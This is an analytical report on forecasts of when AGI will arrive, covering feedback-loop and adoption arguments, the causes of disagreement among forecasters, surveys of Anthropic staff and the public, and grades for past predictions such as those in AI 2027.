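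None of this would matter much if AI could make itself vastly more efficient using the chips that companies already have. Researchers call this a *software-only singularity*, and Erdil gives three reasons to doubt it. Research involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it may be nearly as hard as automating remote work in general. Researchers also need data and chips for experiments, so multiplying researchers without adding either would soon stop helping. Many of the best software improvements work only in very large systems, so a company can't find them without building such systems.

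In 2025 Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" but gave about a 10% chance that AI software would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next decade, while the supply of chips no more than doubled. In November 2026 he gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years. The definitions differ, but he clearly now takes the possibility more seriously. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

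Naam, the futurist who criticizes METR's time horizons, has tried to measure the feedback loop. Suppose that each unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce another r units. The total is then

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r),

which stays finite as long as r is below 1. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified version, that means an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI's help would add only 11% to 25% to the original progress. The economists Garicano and Imas, whose work Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes, also conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

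Data could be a tighter limit than chips. AI can write millions of mathematics problems and train on those whose answers check out, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, but most work can't be checked automatically. Optimists reply that automated researchers would find a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, so it would need only a little data from people. Patel and a Princeton student compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. This seems to favor the skeptics, but most of the gains from better data came from filtering text and generating artificial data. AI researchers already do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel thinks AI could do it too.

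METR's report on Anthropic has weakened one part of the bottleneck argument. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam wrote in September that there was no sign of an acceleration, but two months later METR estimated a doubling. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

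But METR didn't test Erdil's central claim. Testing it would require a company to multiply its research effort many times over while keeping its supply of chips about the same, and none has done so. METR's tentative finding of no serious bottleneck also covers only the next 12 months. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which could slow progress more than he predicts if finding better methods depends heavily on experiments. He leans towards Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of chips wouldn't slow the search for better methods.

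### How quickly does work change?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have the most developed theory of slow adoption, which they call "AI as normal technology". By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they expect AI to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They mean that it will do so in the same way as earlier technologies such as electricity, through a series of stages that each take time. Narayanan gives an example of each stage in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the thesis:

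| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and abilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn those abilities into products | An AI code editor |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Some people start to use the products | Individuals create simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion: adaptation | People and organizations change how they work | Highly personalized software |

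Benchmarks measure only the invention stage, and faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages. A company that buys an AI system still has to find out where it fails, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Mounk), Garicano says that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

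Narayanan restated the thesis in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers. He said the framework applies "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Data on adoption seem to support the thesis, though the figures depend heavily on what counts as using AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. A year earlier, adoption looked flat. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put it at 11%, but that figure is weighted by number of employees, so it isn't directly comparable with the later one. In The Tribune's *AI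 adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of the small firms in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Those firms are probably keener on AI than most, because all of them had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training program.

AI's economic effects have been small so far. Researchers surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firms used AI. But 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was only 0.29%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives expected AI to add 1.4% to productivity over the next three years. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* notes that this is about five times the past gain. The survey ended before most of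 the progress of 2026, so it can't show whether AI's effects have grown since.

AI helps most in software, but even there much of the benefit disappears before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. App stores had moderately more new apps, but people didn't use apps more than before.

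Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for a person's work. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, and with equal weight on both kinds of effort, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, each starting at 1. Raising A by 180% raises output by only 24%. Raising it without limit gets to just 26%, because people can't keep up. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the 30% that the study found. The limit would disappear if AI took over the human steps as well, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works.

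More recent data can't yet show whether this is happening. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public AGENTS.md files on GitHub, which hold instructions for coding agents, and finds that people are creating more public software. But it can't establish how much of that software is usable.

Alexander offers the most specific reply to the argument from slow adoption. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being common in them. AI has spread faster than the PC at nearly every comparable stage, and AGI could do much of the work of installing itself, such as connecting to a firm's systems and training its staff. He thinks regulation is the main reason adoption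 could take longer than three years, but notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years.

Patel also argued in 2025 that large companies were making little use of AI because it is hard to get humanlike work out of a system that doesn't learn on the job, not because they were stubborn. If he is right, low adoption partly reflects missing abilities, and adoption could speed up sharply once AI has them. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, similarly argues that a technology often spreads quickly in an industry once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself there.

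The evidence from 2026 still supports the case for slow economic change. It has much less bearing on the shortest timelines, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to be useful only to the company that develops it. Alexander's median estimate of the time between AGI and AI that surpasses top human geniuses in most fields is four years, so he expects such AI to arrive while many offices are still adopting AGI. Slow adoption would delay AGI only if AI companies need widespread use of their products to pay for chips or to collect data about real work. Erdil thinks AI will have to automate much of the economy before progress can accelerate substantially, whereas Patel thinks automated researchers could do most of what is needed inside the companies.

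## Where does the disagreement come from?

Published AGI dates are spread out both because each forecaster is unsure and because forecasters disagree. In Lifland's December 2025 forecast for Automated Coder, the 10th percentile was 2027 and the 90th was 2085, so one person's uncertainty covered most of the range of headline dates. Even if every forecaster had agreed on that distribution, the date would have been just as uncertain.

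### Uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose we pick a forecaster at random and then draw an arrival year from that person's forecast. The variance of the result, a standard measure of spread, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance of the forecasters' means.

Suppose one forecaster, Ann, has a mean date of 2032 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and another, Ben, has a mean date of 2048 with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance within their forecasts is (4² + 10²) / 2 = 58. Each mean is 8 years from the overall mean of 2040, so the variance of the means is 8² = 64. The total variance is 58 + 64 = 122, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 years. Disagreement between Ann and Ben accounts for 52% of the total variance.

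Now suppose Ann decides Ben is right and adopts his forecast. They no longer disagree, but the standard deviation has only fallen from 11 years to 10. If Ben had adopted Ann's forecast instead, it would have fallen to 4. How much uncertainty is removed by resolving a disagreement therefore depends on how certain the adopted forecast is.

Murphy and colleagues did this calculation for LEAP's experts. Forecasters' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between them made up the other 51%. The calculation covers every question in the first three surveys that asked for a range as well as a best guess, such as what share of work hours AI will assist or what AI will score on a hard mathematics test. It doesn't cover AGI dates, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about in a later survey.

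The combined forecasts vary both because forecasters disagree and because each forecaster is uncertain, and the balance differs by question. For the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the combined forecast had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance came from forecasters' own uncertainty. This means a typical uncertainty of about 16 points and a typical disagreement of about 15. For the share of new drug sales in 2030 that will come from drugs AI discovered, disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance. These figures depend partly on the curves the researchers fitted to each person's answers, since the panelists didn't describe the extremes of their forecasts.

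Variance doesn't work well for AGI dates, because an arrival year has no defined variance if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. An alternative is to use the probability of arrival by a fixed year, so that a forecast of probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers on full automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. As a crude approximation, suppose half of the researchers said 1% and half said 60%. The average is 30.5%, the total variance is 0.305 × 0.695 ≈ 0.212, and the variance between forecasters is 0.295² ≈ 0.087. Disagreement would then account for about 41% of the total variance, not far from the half in LEAP.

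### Starting points and readings of the evidence

Forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. The two AI Impacts dates, for example, were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and 56 years apart in the 2024 one. But Sentinel gives an earlier date than LEAP for a harder milestone, so there must be other causes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

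Forecasters start from different assumptions about how quickly the world can change. One LEAP expert argued that radical change in major systems simply takes longer than four or five years. Someone who starts from the growth of computing power, or of the tasks AI can complete, will expect much faster change. New evidence doesn't necessarily bring two such people together, even if they interpret it in the same way. By Bayes' rule,

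odds after the evidence = odds before × K,

where K is how many times more likely the evidence is if AGI is coming by the date in question than if it isn't. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and another gives it 5%, and both see evidence with a K of 4. The first moves to 80% and the second to 17%, so the gap between them widens from 45 points to 63. After a second, equally strong piece of evidence the gap is still 48 points. It takes a third to narrow it to 21.

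People also disagree about K. When LEAP asked about AI progress by 2030, one expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five. Another thought progress over roughly the same period had been immense, and so expected highly autonomous systems. One panelist believed experts widely agreed that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". METR and Naam have a more technical version of this disagreement, over how fast AI's time horizon is growing.

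### Inside information, selection and interest

The best data on whether AI is speeding up AI research include companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes, which outsiders rarely see. METR examined some of Anthropic's data in the fall of 2026, and its report led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts much earlier. This suggests private information accounts for some of the gap between insiders and outsiders. But insiders disagree too, since Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress at about the same time.

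Selection is another possible cause. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, study its risks and answer surveys about it. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with risks from AI, made up 14% of those LEAP invited and 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed, so uneven response rates don't explain LEAP's forecasts. But reweighting can't correct for why people entered the field or whom the institute chose to invite.

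Critics of AI companies most often attribute the disagreement to financial interest. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* argues that outlandish growth forecasts have fueled investment in AI, and points out that Anthropic has roughly $1 trillion in commitments it can't cancel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a circular process in which the companies that invest the most also make the boldest forecasts, and the forecasts and the spending seem to confirm each other. A company might also invest heavily without expecting AGI soon, because falling behind a competitor that got there first would be disastrous.

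A forecaster's stake in a forecast is a reason to discount it, but doesn't show that it is wrong. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI, yet it predicts AGI about as early as AI companies do. Some skeptics also have a stake, such as academics who have spent their careers on alternatives to language models. The effect of money is hard to isolate because the people who stand to gain from AI usually also have inside information and chose to join the industry.

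### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) shows how large the combined effect of these causes can be. For this study, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions in August. The table combines their main findings with further results from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

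| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a professional | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

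The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults said AI would *never* be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

The two surveys differed in method. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out the 12–21% who did so on each question. Staff could only skip questions. These differences are too small to explain a gap of 91% to 39%. Public opinion may also be moving, since the Nobel figure was 44% in a repeat survey in September, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

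TecnoAndroid argues that if better access to AI explained the gap, staff would also have a higher opinion of today's AI. This is a fair objection, but private information could still explain the gap. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that Anthropic's employees often get to try unreleased models. Someone who has used several generations of AI before their release may have learned mainly how quickly AI improves.

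Experience with AI seems to explain only a small part of the gap. US workers in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI thought it could do 40% of their work by 2030, which is 12 points above the average worker but 35 points below Anthropic's staff. The remaining gap could come from inside information, better tools, selection, financial interest or the kind of work people do at Anthropic, and the survey can't separate these.

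The evidence for selection is better. Sacher and colleagues fed five of each person's answers into an economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also put a short version of the questions on its website, and the 23,075 visitors who completed it gave answers that implied growth of 12.5%. So people who chose to take a quiz about AI and the economy were about 60% of the way from the public to the staff. The comparison is rough, because some of the visitors may work in AI and they came from 146 countries. But most presumably had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models and no job there to protect.

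### Does discussion close the gap?

Forecasters seem to disagree for reasons beyond not having heard one another's arguments. In 2022, 169 forecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after the structured discussion, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

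In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability. Real forecasters aren't perfectly rational, but the theorem suggests that when their disagreement persists through months of discussion, either they started from different assumptions or they don't trust one another's judgment enough to change their minds.

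The institute later brought together a group worried about AI and a group of skeptics, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' most important questions were often different. The skeptics' questions tended to be about whether AI would develop lethal technologies or visibly try to gain power in harmful ways. In many cases, investigating one group's uncertainties wouldn't have persuaded the other. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these didn't seem to matter much to either group.

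The groups disagreed less when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a large fall in human well-being. Part of their disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe this century therefore seems to come from different views about when powerful AI will cause serious harm and what form the harm will take.

In 2025, METR and the institute ran a small pilot survey to examine more directly what evidence would bring forecasters' views closer together. They surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. One question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

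| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition narrows the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters change their forecasts. They seem to have doubted that AI would become this good at research more than they doubted what would follow if it did. Both groups thought that success on a set of *day-long* research tasks would tell them little, since many of them already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

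The experts and superforecasters agreed about the pace of AI but not about its consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimates were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%, a difference of at least 36 times. Supposing that progress became three or even ten times as fast didn't close this gap, because both groups raised their estimates by similar factors. For example, tripling 0.4% gives 1.2%, while tripling 18% gives 54%.

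In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. These differences may explain the disagreement. The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so a larger survey could easily produce different medians. But the gap on extreme events is so wide that it would probably remain.

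### When AI arrives and what it does

A much larger study of the US economy points the same way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario and forecast the economy under each one. A person's overall forecast for economic growth should then be

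g = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃,

where the p's are the chances of the three scenarios and the g's are the growth rates the person expects in them. Two people can disagree about the p's, which are beliefs about the pace of AI, or about the g's, which are beliefs about its effects. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from the g's.

The economists' answers help explain this. On average they gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, so most of them weren't dismissing AI. But even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, they forecast growth of only 3.5%. That is about one point above the 2.5% the median respondent in each group expected overall. If rapid progress adds only about a point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 50% adds 0.4 points to the overall forecast. But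 if two people both give the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and one expects 15% growth in it while the other expects 3.5%, their overall forecasts will differ by 2.3 points.

Similar overall forecasts can also hide disagreement. Two people might both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. If one gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, and the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 7%, both forecast 2.5% overall. The economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but the range of outcomes they considered plausible was much wider in the rapid scenario.

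Differences between the five groups were small compared with the disagreement within them, so working for an AI company can't be the main reason people disagree about growth. Anthropic's survey seems to contradict this, with growth of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, but its respondents didn't forecast growth themselves. Anthropic put everyone's answers through a single model, so people couldn't disagree about how the economy would respond to a given set of answers. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median was 2.5%, less than half of what Anthropic's model produced from the public's answers. The two surveys used different samples and took place months apart, but much of the difference probably comes from the model. Within that model, the largest contributor to the gap between staff and the public was how much time they thought AI saves, which is a belief about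 AI's effects and not about when it will arrive.

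## How accurate have past forecasts been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Many later forecasters also expected AGI too soon. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and a co-author reviewed old predictions and found that forecasters tended to put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the recent AI Impacts surveys show the same tendency.

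So far, the surveys don't fit well with the suspicion that researchers always say "about 20 years". If researchers did this, their estimated wait would stay the same from survey to survey. Instead, their estimate for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The last two estimates are both within the 15-to-25-year range, so readers will have reason to suspect this again if the estimates stop shrinking.

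Since 2022, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake about what AI can do.

### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their final forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organizers now know the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

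| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had expected this in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

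The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so each group made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. We therefore can't multiply the probabilities as if the results were independent, which would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, but the superforecasters were more cautious and so erred less. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Superforecasters seem to expect less change in general, which makes them more accurate about technologies that progress more slowly than expected, but less accurate about AI.

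Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a website and newsletter, recruited 421 forecasters to predict AI progress during 2025, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

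| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
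| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was on revenue, partly because their starting figure dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the corrected figure would have brought it to only $19 billion.

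They also gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time.

LEAP's panelists were further off. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published a scorecard in October 2026 comparing the panel's forecasts with the outcomes. He isn't a neutral judge, because he grades his own forecasts too, but he concludes that he also underestimated the pace of progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. AI had already scored about 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

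Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. This was again well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

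Other sources support the outcomes Todd reported. Epoch AI gives nearly the same FrontierMath score for 2025, and METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Todd put Anthropic's annualized revenue in September at about $65 billion. In November, Fortune reported on a securities filing that showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized.

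Todd blames his mistakes partly on not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores. A low score can climb quickly, because a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Extending a trend isn't simple either, because the result depends on the starting score. In the table, FrontierMath scores rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 2.2. The same increase in the odds during 2026 would bring the score to 60%. But the 24% came from OpenAI's o3 model, which arrived just as people were making their forecasts. Starting from the previous record of 2%, the same method gives 96%, which is much closer to what happened.

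### The mathematics forecast

The most striking error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved two Millennium Prize problems in 2026, resolving the Navier–Stokes problem in September and proving the Riemann hypothesis in November. The forecast in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050, so researchers had not moved this date earlier, although they had moved the one for high-level machine intelligence.

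A median of 2054 doesn't mean that researchers ruled out 2026. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a solution is the same every year until one arrives. A median wait of 30 years then implies a chance of

1 − 2^(−1.75/30) ≈ 4%

that it arrives within the first 21 months. So a typical respondent could have considered this outcome unlikely without considering it impossible. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. One of the few people to predict it was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

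AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged them "just right" overall. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications. They also overestimated economic indicators, though by less.

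Forecasts of small economic effects have held up so far. Most forecasters expected no large change in growth or employment by now, and Todd finds none. But people with short timelines mostly expected this too, so the result is weak evidence about whose AGI timelines are right. Todd, for example, thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while.

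### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it makes many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on those measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted the predictions. They averaged first within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do.

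The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the top AI score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

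The group did badly at predicting *uplift*, the speedup that AI gives to AI research. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts points out that uplift was only 17% of what the group had predicted and that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction. This criticism is serious because the fast progress later in the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. The figure is low mainly because the group now thinks it overestimated uplift at the start of 2025. By its revised estimates, uplift had only reached the scenario's starting level by the end of that year.

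A preliminary analysis of new data in July 2026 raised the estimated pace to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they combined them. At 75%, Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027. Anthropic's actual revenue is now well above the $38 billion a year that the scenario projected for the leading company in September 2026.

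Some of the political and commercial predictions have been less accurate. The group's largest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI, a mistake the AI Digest's forecasters also made. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026, but there is no sign that it has. The scenario also predicted that the best American company would lead its rivals by three to nine months, but by early 2026 the group put the real lead at zero to two months.

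*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was more favorable. It found that everything the scenario had dated to August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, which is about 80% of the predicted pace. According to the post, these were the easiest predictions to verify.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), has a better reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it for getting nearly everything right. Among the errors it lists are two events that the scenario predicted too late. The scenario had AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. Scott Alexander, who wrote this review, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the most favorable assessments of both scenarios come from people involved in them.

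### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders have missed several dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The only one that came true was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025.

Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The fifth prediction came from the researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The site chooses the most prominent predictions and uses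 AI models to check its verdicts, so its record of one in five is not an estimate of how often company leaders are right.

Todd judges the leaders more kindly, finding them only slightly too optimistic. He thinks people should have expected whatever a leader promised in six months to take between six and 18. The two verdicts differ partly because the AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as wrong. Amodei's prediction about code looks like this kind of miss, since AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026. Hinton's looks like a larger miss, because a shortage of radiologists persists years after his deadline. Leaders' dates for what AI will be able to do therefore need less adjustment than their dates for when it will replace workers.

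Another prediction comes due soon. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research put the chance of this at about 6%.

### What frequent revisions say about confidence

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published more of their past forecasts than almost anyone else. The table gives each forecaster's median date for AGI, based on the AI Futures Project's record and the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

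| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By November 2026, the group gave AI of this kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

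Part of the swing came from the group's models. The model published with *AI 2027* gave a median of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that its replacement put full coding automation about three to five years later, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The group complained that newspapers had mistaken the model's output, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's own view. Within a year, both men had moved their forecasts sharply earlier in response to the evidence.

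Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had a similar experience. In August 2025, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, had not happened. The horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. By April 2026, METR had measured a horizon of more than 17 hours.

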